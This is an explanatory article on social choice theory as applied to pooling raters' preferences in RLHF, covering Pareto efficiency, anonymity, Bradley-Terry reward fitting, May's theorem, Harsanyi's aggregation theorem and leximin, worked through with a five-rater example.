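# Pareto efficiency and anonymity in aggregating preferences across multiple raters

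## What do Pareto efficiency, anonymity and identity-sensitivity mean when raters disagree?

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one collective judgement. Electoral officials do it with ballots, and developers of language models do it when they ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model on their choices. People disagree, so someone has to pick a method, and two sensible methods can give different results from the same choices. Social choice theory is the study of such methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it from Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France to the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who started with conditions that a method might have to meet and asked which methods meet them.

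Pareto efficiency, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the collective result ranks it higher. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on which rater cast which ballot. A method whose result does depend on this is identity-sensitive, though that term has another use too.

### Profiles and aggregation rules

Suppose a user asks a language model for a joke about a religion, and the model produces three answers: a sharp joke (a), a mild joke (b) and a refusal (c). Five raters rank them.

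| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 4, 5 | b | c | a |

All five prefer the mild joke to the refusal. Three of the five prefer the sharp joke to the mild one.

A profile is the full list of rankings, one per rater. Write $x \succ_i y$ when rater $i$ strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, $x \sim_i y$ when the rater finds them equally good, and $x \succsim_i y$ when either holds. The same symbols without the $i$ stand for the collective ranking. Arrow allowed ties and required only that each person can compare any two options and that the comparisons are transitive (if a person ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, and $y$ at least as high as $z$, they also rank $x$ at least as high as $z$). Three options then allow 13 different orderings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), or six without ties. Five raters can therefore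 produce 371,293 profiles with ties and 7,776 without. Each individual keeps the same place in the list across all profiles, as *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) points out, so a profile records who reported what, which a rule may or may not use.

An aggregation rule is a function from profiles to collective results. The result may be a ranking, a single winner, a set of scores or a probability distribution over the answers. Two procedures that always give the same result on the same profile are the same rule, even if they compute it differently. This makes it possible to study a long training pipeline with the tools of voting theory.

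Pairwise majority voting and the Borda count produce different orders from the five ballots. Pairwise majority voting compares the answers two at a time. The sharp joke beats both the mild joke and the refusal by 3 to 2, and the mild joke beats the refusal by 5 to 0, so the order is a, b, c. The Borda count gives an answer one point for each rival that each rater ranks below it. The sharp joke gets 6 points (two from each of three raters), the mild joke 7 and the refusal 2, so the order is b, a, c.

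### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of fine-tuning language models on human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer pools these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Because each answer gets only one score, this process has to combine the judgements of raters who disagree. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that this kind of aggregation is usually done implicitly or not at all in AI development.

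In RLHF the implicit rule is in most cases a statistical model that goes back to Bradley and Terry. It gives each answer $x$ a reward $r(x)$, and makes the probability that $x$ beats $y$ depend on the difference between the two rewards alone:

$$\Pr[x \succ y] = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. To fit the model, the developer looks for the rewards under which the observed comparisons are most likely. Let $n_{x \succ y}$ be the number of times that raters chose $x$ over $y$. Maximising the likelihood comes to the same thing as minimising the cross-entropy loss, which Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write in terms of these counts:

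$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{x \neq y} n_{x \succ y} \, \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,r(y) - r(x)}\right)$$

Each comparison adds a penalty, which is small if the rater's preferred answer has a much higher reward than the other answer and grows as that lead shrinks or reverses. Raters affect the loss only through the counts, so if two raters exchanged all their judgements, neither the counts nor the loss would change.

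Five raters and three pairs make fifteen comparisons. With the refusal's reward set to zero (only differences matter), the loss is lowest when the mild joke has a reward of about 1.55 and the sharp joke about 1.24. The fitted model therefore gives the sharp joke a 42% chance of beating the mild one, although 60% of the raters chose it. This happens because each answer has a single reward that must fit all of its comparisons. The mild joke's 5–0 win over the refusal raises its reward, while the sharp joke's two losses to the refusal lower its own. The resulting order matches the Borda order, which is consistent with a proof by Siththaranjan and co-authors, cited by Ge and colleagues, that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda counts when nothing restricts the rewards. The model also gives the mild joke only an 82% chance of beating the refusal, although all five raters preferred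 it. Had the raters compared only those two answers, the loss would have kept falling as the gap between their rewards widened, without reaching a minimum.

In real pipelines, unlike in this small case, a rater usually sees only some of the pairs, and the reward model must use features of the text to score answers that no rater has seen. Ge and colleagues showed that, as a result, pooled training can violate even a unanimous preference when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features.

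The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, here called the policy, writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. With the rewards above, training would favour the mild joke over the sharp one, the opposite of the result under majority rule.

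### What each condition requires

Weak Pareto applies where agreement is complete:

$$\text{if } x \succ_i y \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } x \succ y$$

For the five raters, Pareto efficiency requires only that the mild joke rank above the refusal. The sharp joke may come first, second or last. If the rule picks a single winner instead of producing a ranking, the refusal must not win.

Ge and colleagues call this condition Pareto optimality and say that every standard voting method satisfies it in the classical setting, which is slightly overstated for full rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists plurality rule as a violator because it orders options only by their number of first places. If all five raters put the sharp joke first and the mild joke second, plurality leaves the mild joke and the refusal tied at zero votes, even though they all prefer the mild joke. But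 plurality's winner is always some rater's favourite, so no other answer can be preferred by everyone.

Strict Pareto also covers raters who are indifferent:

$$\text{if } x \succsim_i y \text{ for every } i \text{ and } x \succ_j y \text{ for some } j, \text{ then } x \succ y$$

Change the example so that raters 4 and 5 find the mild joke and the refusal equally good. Three raters then prefer the mild joke and nobody prefers the refusal. Strict Pareto still requires the mild joke to rank higher, while weak Pareto no longer requires anything. Pareto indifference deals with the remaining case, in which nobody sees a difference:

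$$\text{if } x \sim_i y \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } x \sim y$$

Many authors call strict Pareto "strong Pareto", but definitions of strong Pareto vary. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) lists strong Pareto and Pareto indifference as separate conditions, whereas *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) includes Pareto indifference in strong Pareto.

When raters may not report ties, as in forced-choice labelling, weak and strict Pareto coincide. A rater who does not prefer y to x must then prefer x to y, so "nobody objects" and "everybody agrees" describe the same profiles. But this holds only if every rater has judged the pair, since a missing judgement is neither a tie nor a vote. If a developer treats raters who never saw a pair as indifferent, the two conditions differ again. Forced choice can also hide real indifference. If two of five raters see no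 difference and pick at random, the data may show a 4–1 split even though nobody prefers the option with one vote, and neither condition applies to such a split.

The Pareto conditions apply to one profile at a time. Anonymity, neutrality and independence of irrelevant alternatives restrict how a rule's results on two profiles relate, so they cannot by themselves require any particular ranking of the three answers.

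For anonymity, the two profiles contain the same ballots in different hands. With $R_i$ for the ranking of rater $i$ and $f$ for the rule, it requires, for every way $\tau$ of reshuffling the raters:

$$f(R_1, \dots, R_n) = f(R_{\tau(1)}, \dots, R_{\tau(n)})$$

There are ways to distribute three ballots of one kind and two of another among five people, ten in all, and an anonymous rule gives the same result for each. Majority voting and the Borda count do this, but weighted majority voting with unequal weights does not. If raters 4 and 5 have two votes each and the others have one, the mild joke beats the sharp one by 4 to 3. If raters 4 and 5 then exchange ballots with raters 1 and 2, the sharp joke wins by 5 to 2, even though the set of ballots is the same. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes anonymity as a strong variant of non-dictatorship, the condition that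 no one person's preferences always prevail. A public roll-call vote with equal weights is anonymous in this sense, even though everybody can see who voted how.

Neutrality is the counterpart for answers. If every rater's ballot undergoes the same exchange $\pi$ of answers, the result must undergo it too:

$$f(\pi R) = \pi f(R)$$

A developer might keep the current model's answer unless two thirds of raters prefer another. If three of five raters prefer the sharp joke and two prefer the mild one, neither joke has enough votes to replace the other. The outcome then depends on which joke was the current answer, which violates neutrality. There can be good reasons for such a default, and the presumption of innocence in a jury trial has the same structure.

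Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) says that the collective ranking of two answers may depend only on how raters rank those two against each other. With $R|_{\{x,y\}}$ for the part of a profile that concerns x and y alone:

$$\text{if } R|_{\{x,y\}} = R'|_{\{x,y\}}, \text{ then } f(R)|_{\{x,y\}} = f(R')|_{\{x,y\}}$$

The Borda count fails IIA. Suppose raters 4 and 5 change their minds about the refusal and now put it last, below the sharp joke. No one has changed their view of the sharp joke against the mild one, but the Borda scores become 8 for the sharp joke, 7 for the mild joke and 0 for the refusal, so the winner changes from the mild joke to the sharp one. It is debatable whether this is a defect, because how far apart a rater places two answers might be a rough sign of how much they care. IIA is famous because of Arrow's theorem, which shows that with three or more options,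 no rule can satisfy both IIA and weak Pareto, always produce an ordering whatever people prefer, and also avoid a dictator.

None of this settles whether the sharp joke should beat the mild one. If those were the only two answers, any rule satisfying anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness would choose the sharp joke, because Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only such rule. Positive responsiveness means that a vote moving towards an answer never hurts it and breaks a tie in its favour. When the refusal is also an option, the Borda count, which is just as anonymous and neutral as majority voting, chooses the mild joke.

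### Two meanings of identity-sensitivity

"Identity-sensitivity" has no single standard definition. In voting and labelling, it most naturally describes a rule that violates anonymity by treating raters differently depending on who they are, such as the weighted majority vote in which raters 4 and 5 had double votes.

Writers on welfare ask instead whether comparing two outcomes requires tracking each person's well-being from one to the other. Suppose Ann has 2 units of well-being and Ben has 5. Raising Ann to 3 and leaving Ben at 5 is a Pareto improvement. Raising Ann to 5 and lowering Ben to 3 produces the same two levels, but is not a Pareto improvement because Ben loses. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who has which level, so the Pareto test is identity-sensitive.

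The test nevertheless plays no favourites. Exchange Ann and Ben in both outcomes at once and the verdict stays the same, a property with the name permutation invariance. Anonymity in this literature asks for more than that: two outcomes that differ only in who occupies which level must count as equally good. Even this is compatible with tracking persons. Adler, in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, defends a moral ranking in which every comparison depends on the gains and losses of individuals between the two outcomes, and argues that the ranking satisfies both Pareto and anonymity. (With infinitely many people strict Pareto and this kind of anonymity contradict each other, which is why *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) works with the weaker property.)

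Pairwise labelling separates the two meanings. Each comparison comes from one person who looked at both answers, so the record already links that person to both options. If all five raters judged the pair, a pooled count of 5 to 0 for the mild joke shows that nobody prefers the refusal, even without the raters' names. Giving raters 4 and 5 double votes would require knowing which judgments were theirs.

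### Disagreement as error and disagreement as value

A statistician might object that raters are imperfect instruments and that the task is to estimate the true quality of each answer as accurately as the data allow. That is right for some prompts. If the user had asked for the boiling point of ethanol, a 3–2 split would mean that some raters were wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to such cases. If people err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With raters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

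The joke about a religion is a different kind of case, because raters 4 and 5 may have read all three answers carefully and simply think that mocking a faith is worse than refusing. Arrow had such differences in mind when he traced people's preferences to their tastes and their socially directed values. Adding raters would give the developer a more precise estimate of the share of people who agree with raters 4 and 5, but it wouldn't show that the two are mistaken. Ge and colleagues base their case for studying RLHF through social choice on this point. They argue that maximum likelihood estimation fits a setting in which people make noisy estimates of a common truth, whereas in alignment people can have legitimate differences of opinion. When there is no true ranking to recover, accuracy cannot be the only standard for a rule, and it is reasonable to also ask whether the rule follows unanimous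 preferences and gives each rater the same influence.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish between raters who waver and raters who disagree with each other. A probability of 60% can describe five raters who would each choose the sharp joke three times out of five, or three who would always choose it and two who never would. With one judgement per rater, the counts look alike. Asking the same raters again would help to tell the cases apart, since people who waver will reverse themselves more often than people with settled values.

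Actual data surely contain both. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from several people's preferences, notes that fatigue over long sessions, mood, framing and recently seen examples can change a rater's labels without changing what the rater values. Meeting the conditions does not remove such noise. If all five raters are tired and click on the longer answer, weak Pareto still requires that answer to rank higher.

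Unanimity can also mislead when it rests on conflicting beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both prefer to fight a duel, each because he overestimates his own chances of winning. No single estimate of the odds would support both preferences. Raters could agree in the same way if, for instance, some chose an answer because they thought it was a joke and others because they thought it was serious. Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements. Pareto efficiency is most persuasive when raters understand the answers and want what they say they want.

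## Does either Pareto efficiency or anonymity imply the other?

Neither condition implies the other. For any finite number of raters above one, some rules satisfy both conditions, some satisfy only Pareto efficiency, some satisfy only anonymity, and some satisfy neither. The table shows six rules applied to five raters' rankings of the sharp joke (a), the mild joke (b) and the refusal (c). Raters 1 to 3 rank them a, b, c, and raters 4 and 5 rank them b, c, a.

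| Rule | Weak Pareto | Strict Pareto | Anonymity | Order for the five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rule | no | no | yes | c, a, b |
| Inverse dictatorship of rater 1 | no | no | no | c, b, a |
| Dictatorship of rater 1 | yes | only if ballots have no ties | no | a, b, c |
| Serial dictatorship, raters 1 to 5 | yes | yes | no | a, b, c |
| Borda count | yes | yes | yes | b, a, c |
| Copeland's rule | yes | yes | yes | a, b, c |

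### One rule for each combination

Suppose a developer always ranks the refusal first, then the sharp joke, then the mild one. This constant rule is trivially anonymous, since no ballot affects the result. But it violates Pareto efficiency, because all five raters prefer the mild joke to the refusal. A rule can also violate Pareto efficiency while responding to every rater. Ranking the answers from fewest Borda points to most is anonymous and neutral, but it puts the refusal first. The inverse dictatorship, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls degenerate, reverses rater 1's ranking, so it is neither Pareto efficient nor anonymous.

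Serial dictatorship puts the raters in a fixed order. Rater 1 decides every pair on which rater 1 has a preference, rater 2 decides the pairs that rater 1 leaves tied, and so on down the list. If $k$ is the first rater who is not indifferent between $x$ and $y$, then

$$x \succ y \iff x \succ_k y$$

and if there is no such rater, the two answers tie. This rule satisfies strict Pareto. Suppose that nobody prefers $y$ to $x$ and that somebody prefers $x$. Then some rater is the first with a preference on this pair, and that preference can only be for $x$.

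On the original ballots rater 1 has no ties, so the collective order is rater 1's own ranking, a over b over c. If raters 1 and 4 exchange names, the set of ballots stays the same, but the person now first on the list ranks b over c over a, so that becomes the collective order. The sharp joke drops from first place to last, although three of the five people still like it best.

Rater 2 matters only if rater 1 reports a tie. Suppose rater 1 likes the two jokes equally and puts the refusal last. Rater 2 then breaks the tie in favour of the sharp joke, and the order is a, b, c. If raters 2 and 4 exchange names, the order becomes b, a, c. The new rater 2 also prefers the refusal to the sharp joke, but rater 1 has already ranked those two.

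A plain dictatorship copies rater 1's ranking, including ties. It satisfies weak Pareto because any preference that everyone shares is also rater 1's. It violates strict Pareto when rater 1 is indifferent between the mild joke and the refusal but the other four raters prefer the mild joke, because it leaves the two tied. If ballots can't contain ties, the dictatorship also satisfies strict Pareto.

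The Borda count satisfies both Pareto efficiency and anonymity. It gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on a ballot, then adds the points across ballots. If a rater ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, everything below $y$ is also below $x$, so $x$ gets at least as many points. If the rater strictly prefers $x$, then $y$ is also below $x$, so $x$ gets at least one more point than $y$. So if no rater prefers $y$ to $x$ and at least one prefers $x$ to $y$, $x$ has the higher total, as Pareto efficiency requires. The count is anonymous because the totals do not depend on which rater submitted which ballot.

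Copeland's rule scores an answer by the number of rivals it beats in pairwise majority votes, minus the number that beat it. If nobody prefers $y$ to $x$ and somebody prefers $x$, then $x$ beats $y$. It also beats every rival that $y$ beats, and any rival that beats $x$ also beats $y$, so $x$ scores at least two points more than $y$. When raters can report ties, this result depends on how a win is defined. If a win required more than half of all raters, two answers would be tied when one rater had a preference and the other four were indifferent, and strict Pareto would fail. Bubboloni and Gori (2016), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, define the rule with such an absolute majority, but they consider only strict rankings, for which the two definitions agree. They list the Borda, Copeland, Minimax and Kemeny rules as efficient, anonymous and neutral methods of choosing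 winners.

For the five raters, Copeland's rule gives the sharp joke 2 points, the mild joke 0 and the refusal −2, so the sharp joke wins. Their Borda points are 6, 7 and 2, so the mild joke wins under Borda. The results differ because Copeland's rule counts only wins and losses in pairwise contests, while an answer's Borda points equal the total number of votes it receives in them. The sharp joke wins both its contests by 3 to 2, which makes 6 votes. The mild joke loses to the sharp joke by 2 to 3 and beats the refusal by 5 to 0, which makes 7.

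The two conditions allow even more than this disagreement suggests. If the collective ranking may contain ties, five of the 13 possible orders put the mild joke above the refusal, and anonymity rules out none of the five. One of them is b, c, a, which puts the majority's favourite last. A rule could return this order whenever any three people submit the first kind of ballot and the other two submit the second, and follow the Borda count on all other profiles. It would satisfy both anonymity and strict Pareto. Nobody would recommend such a rule, but rejecting it requires a reason beyond these two conditions. A developer who wanted to assume nothing further could use what Bubboloni and Gori call the Pareto rule, which selects every answer that no other answer beats unanimously. Here it would select both jokes without choosing between them.

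### What each condition does imply

Strict Pareto gives every rater some influence. Suppose every rater except $i$ is indifferent between $x$ and $y$. Strict Pareto then requires ranking $x$ above $y$ if rater $i$ prefers $x$, and $y$ above $x$ if rater $i$ prefers $y$, so changing rater $i$'s ballot alone can change the result.

The influence may be tiny. In a serial dictatorship, rater 5 can decide a pair only if the first four raters are all indifferent about it. If each of them were equally likely to hold any of the 13 orderings of three answers, this would happen in about 0.28% of profiles. Under forced choice it would never happen, and a dictatorship can then satisfy strict Pareto while ignoring everyone except the dictator. The proof therefore works only if raters can report indifference. Weak Pareto does not guarantee each rater any influence even when ties are allowed.

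Anonymity rules out a dictator when there are at least two raters. Suppose that rater 1 were a dictator under an anonymous rule. Let rater 1 prefer $x$ to $y$ and rater 2 prefer $y$ to $x$, so that the rule ranks $x$ higher. If the two exchange ballots, rater 1 now prefers $y$, and a dictator's preference prevails, so the rule must rank $y$ higher. But anonymity requires the same result as before, which is a contradiction. (With a single rater there is nobody to exchange ballots with, and a dictatorship is anonymous.)

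The same exchange shows that anonymity gives raters equal influence. If rater 1 can change the result at some profile by replacing one ballot with another, then rater 2 can do the same at the profile in which the two have traded ballots. That influence can be zero, as it is under the constant rule. A rule that violates anonymity need not have a dictator. For example, a Borda count that doubles the points from raters 4 and 5 satisfies strict Pareto, and any three raters who agree on a pair of answers can still sometimes outweigh those two.

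### Two answers and May's theorem

May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that, with only two answers, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, presents the original set-up, in which each vote is 1 for $x$, −1 for $y$ or 0 for indifference, and the result is also 1, −1 or 0.

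The proof has three steps. First, by anonymity, the result depends only on how many votes of each kind there are. Second, suppose that $x$ and $y$ have equally many votes. Exchanging the two answers turns every 1 into −1 and every −1 into 1. The counts don't change, so the result must stay the same. But by neutrality it must also change sign, so it must be 0. Third, suppose that $x$ is ahead by some number of votes. If we change that many of its votes to 0, the result is a tie. We then change them back one at a time. By positive responsiveness, the first vote breaks the tie in favour of $x$ and the later ones cannot undo this. By neutrality, the same argument works when $y$ is ahead.

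May's theorem doesn't assume a Pareto condition, but it implies strict Pareto. If nobody prefers $y$ and somebody prefers $x$, then $x$ has more votes and wins under majority rule. So anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness together imply strict Pareto when there are two answers.

If strict Pareto replaced positive responsiveness, the conditions would no longer single out majority rule. Consider a rule on which an answer wins if somebody prefers it and nobody opposes it, and every other profile is a tie. This rule is anonymous and neutral and satisfies strict Pareto. When the two jokes are the only options, a 3 to 2 split is a tie, and it remains a tie if another rater switches to the sharp joke, making the split 4 to 1. Majority rule chooses the sharp joke in both cases.

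With three or more answers, pairwise majorities can form a cycle, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy all of his conditions. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin offer an alternative to May's argument that covers this case. Their five conditions are Pareto, anonymity, neutrality, IIA, and decisiveness in all but exceptional cases. They show that majority rule satisfies all five on a larger class of domains (sets of rankings that voters might hold) than essentially any other voting rule. Their argument depends heavily on IIA, which the Borda count violates, so it will not persuade someone who thinks the mild joke's 5–0 win over the refusal is evidence for ranking it above the sharp joke.

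The information on the ballot also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a May-style theorem by Goodin and List that supports plurality rule. They argue for plurality rule where voters report only their first choices, so there are no lower rankings to ignore.

### Utilities and Harsanyi's theorem

None of these rules considers how much each rater cares. Suppose the choice between the jokes matters twice as much to raters 4 and 5 as to the others. The mild joke then has the larger total at stake, 4 to 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that total utility is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to that person's stake. Such weighting need not violate anonymity, because if raters report their stakes on their ballots, the stakes move with the ballots when two raters swap them. The rule is identity-sensitive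 if the developer instead attaches the weights to particular people.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi derived a rule for adding utilities from a Pareto condition. He considered preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A model that tells the sharp joke 40% of the time and otherwise refuses offers such a lottery. Suppose a rater's utility scale runs from 0 for the refusal to 1 for the sharp joke. If the rater is indifferent between this lottery and the mild joke for certain, the mild joke has utility 0.4 for that rater. Such utilities exist if the rater's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which require them to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy independence. Independence means that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance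 of a third does not change which one the rater prefers.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every individual's preferences satisfy these axioms, that the collective ranking of lotteries satisfies them too, and that the collective ranking respects a Pareto condition on lotteries. It follows that the collective utility is a weighted sum:

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x) + \text{constant}$$

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato explains that the signs of the weights depend on the Pareto condition. Under Pareto indifference alone, weights may be negative. If the collective ranking must also treat one lottery as at least as good as another whenever everyone does, some set of non-negative weights represents it. Strict Pareto makes these weights positive.

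Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs little mathematics. Put Ann's and Ben's utilities on scales from 0 to 1, write $(s,t)$ for an outcome that gives Ann $s$ and Ben $t$, and set $W(0,0)=0$. Compare two coin flips. The first leads to $(s,t)$ or $(0,0)$, the second to $(s,0)$ or $(0,t)$. Ann has an even chance of $s$ in both, and Ben has an even chance of $t$ in both. Each of them is therefore indifferent, and by Pareto the flips are equally good:

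$$\tfrac12 W(s,t) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(s,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,t)$$

Hence $W(s,t) = W(s,0) + W(0,t)$. For both people, moreover, $(s,0)$ is exactly as good as a lottery that gives $(1,0)$ with probability $s$ and $(0,0)$ otherwise, so $W(s,0) = s\,W(1,0)$. The same holds for Ben, which leaves

$$W(s,t) = s\,W(1,0) + t\,W(0,1)$$

Ann's weight is $W(1,0)$. As in the earlier argument about influence, strict Pareto makes this weight positive, because $(1,0)$ is better than $(0,0)$ for Ann and no worse for Ben.

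The proof assumes that Ann's and Ben's outcomes can occur in any combination. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's proof also relied on this assumption, which he made explicit only in 1992. The theorem holds without the assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. For example, if raters 1, 2 and 3 had identical utilities, only the total of their weights would matter.

Either joke can win under the formula, depending on the utilities and weights. Suppose each rater's favourite has utility 1 and their last choice has utility 0. If everyone places the middle answer exactly halfway, equal weights of 1 give the sharp joke 3, the mild joke 3.5 and the refusal 1, which are half the Borda points. If raters 1, 2 and 3 value the mild joke at only 0.3, it gets 2.9 and the sharp joke wins with 3. If they value it at 0.4, the mild joke wins by 3.2 to 3. But strict Pareto also permits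 raising rater 1's weight from 1 to 100, and the sharp joke would then win by 102 to 42.8.

### Where equal weights come from

An anonymous weighted sum of utilities cannot favour one rater over another. Suppose $x$ gives Ann utility 1 and Ben 0, and $y$ gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. The weighted sums are $w_{Ann}$ for $x$ and $w_{Ben}$ for $y$. If Ann and Ben swap utility functions, the two sums swap too. An anonymous rule must rank $x$ and $y$ the same way before and after the swap, so the weights must be equal.

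Equal weights have little meaning, however, until Ann's and Ben's utilities share a unit. Doubling all of Ann's numbers describes the same preferences, and halving her weight then leaves the collective ranking as it was:

$$w_{Ann}\, u_{Ann} = \tfrac{w_{Ann}}{2}\,(2u_{Ann})$$

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had therefore not derived utilitarianism, since the weights might depend on the utility functions they were supposed to combine. Mongin (1994) responded with a version of the theorem that covers many profiles at once. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, keep a single profile of preferences but let the utility functions that represent it vary. This lets them state anonymity as a condition on lists of utilities. From strict Pareto, anonymity and independence, they derive the unweighted sum. If they drop anonymity and add continuity,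 they get a weighted sum with positive weights that may differ. They also prove that independence, when imposed on rankings of utility lists, is equivalent to a form of comparability in which changing everyone's unit by the same factor, and each person's zero point separately, never affects the ranking.

This doesn't tell a developer how to find the common unit. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism but admit that they do not show that the weights are equal. The obvious convention of scaling every rater's scores from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best gives a rater with mild preferences the same range as one with intense preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same difficulty for welfare, where it seems unfair to treat a modest person eating cheap food as no better or worse off than someone who is satisfied only by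 caviar.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem requires comparisons between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome thought it presupposed them and Jeffrey thought they could be derived from it, while Nebel argues that neither is true. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, and their proof seems to support this view. Ann's weight is the collective value of giving Ann her best outcome and Ben his worst, and a person could assign that value without claiming to measure how strongly Ann or Ben feels.

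### Objections to Harsanyi's premises

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, separates objections to the premises from objections to what Harsanyi concluded from them.

One disputed premise is that the collective ranking should satisfy expected utility theory. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the theory's independence axiom fails for collective judgements. If Ann and Ben have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben. Independence then implies that flipping a coin is no better than simply giving it to one of them, yet the flip seems fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the fairness belongs in the description of the outcome, so that "Ben loses after a fair draw" differs from "Ben loses without one". This preserves independence, but the simple proof requires outcomes that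 can be freely combined with any lottery, and an outcome that includes its own history cannot be.

The Pareto condition on lotteries can also be disputed. In the first of the proof's two coin flips, with $s = t = 1$, Ann and Ben both get 1 or both get 0. In the second, one of them gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each person's prospects are the same in both flips, but someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first. Such a person can accept Pareto for outcomes and reject it for lotteries. The reply is that this preference benefits neither Ann nor Ben. A committed egalitarian might even prefer the first flip if the winner in the second got 1.01, although Ann and Ben would then both prefer the second. Harsanyi thought that moral evaluation should depend on the evaluations of individuals, and anyone who agrees with him will see this as a serious objection to rejecting Pareto for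 lotteries.

Mongin and d'Aspremont, whose earlier work Greaves cites, raise a different worry about this premise. They argue that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. The probabilities are given in the theorem, so Ann and Ben cannot disagree about them. The objection applies when someone uses the theorem for real choices in which people estimate the risks differently, and it is then a good reason to settle the facts before aggregating.

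Sen and John Weymark accept the premises for the sake of argument but question whether the sum is a sum of well-being. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.47, and two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.16. The equal outcome then ranks higher, although total well-being is 10 in both. This is prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Greaves replies that well-being had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one, and the dispute is largely about words. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list other possible scales, such as counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, but each has assumptions of its own. Much of this can be set aside when combining raters' judgements, because the link between strict Pareto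 and positive weights holds whatever the utilities measure.

### Maximin and leximin

Anonymous rules need not add utilities. Maximin, for example, ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person. It satisfies weak Pareto, since the minimum rises if everyone gains, but it violates strict Pareto. The minimum is 1 in both $(1,1)$ and $(1,5)$, so maximin ranks them equally, while strict Pareto requires $(1,5)$ to rank higher because the second person gains 4 units and the first loses nothing.

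Leximin fixes this by comparing the second worst-off people when the worst-off are equally well off, then the third, and so on until it finds a difference. Here it compares 5 with 1 and ranks $(1,5)$ higher. Leximin satisfies strict Pareto because if nobody loses and somebody gains, then after sorting each list from lowest to highest, no entry has fallen and at least one has risen, so the first difference favours the improvement. Serial dictatorship extends dictatorship in a similar way, by passing ties to the next person on a fixed list. Leximin remains anonymous because it passes ties to the next position from the bottom, whoever occupies it.

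Leximin and the unweighted sum both satisfy Pareto efficiency and anonymity, but they often rank outcomes differently. Between $(2,2)$ and $(1,100)$, leximin chooses the first and the sum chooses the second. They also require different information. Leximin, like maximin, requires comparing who is worse off, while the sum requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's loss. For example, adding 10 to all of the first person's utilities leaves every comparison of sums unchanged, but it can change maximin's ranking. Maximin ranks $(1,1)$ and $(1,5)$ equally, but after the addition it ranks $(11,5)$ above $(11,1)$, because the second person is now worst off in both.

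If leximin ranks lotteries by each person's expected utility, it violates two premises of Harsanyi's theorem, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of something worse never reverse a strict preference. Leximin ranks $(1,5)$ above $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ above $(0,0)$. But mixing $(1,5)$ with any chance of $(0,0)$, however small, gives a lottery that ranks below $(1,1)$, because the first person's expected utility drops below 1. Leximin violates independence because it ranks $(1,1)$ above $(0,3)$ but reverses that order when each is mixed with an even chance of $(4,0)$, which makes the expected utilities $(2.5, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1.5)$. People who share Diamond's view may not mind, since leximin ranks a coin flip between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which gives each person an expected utility of one half, above either outcome.

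## Which further requirements make Pareto efficiency and anonymity conflict?

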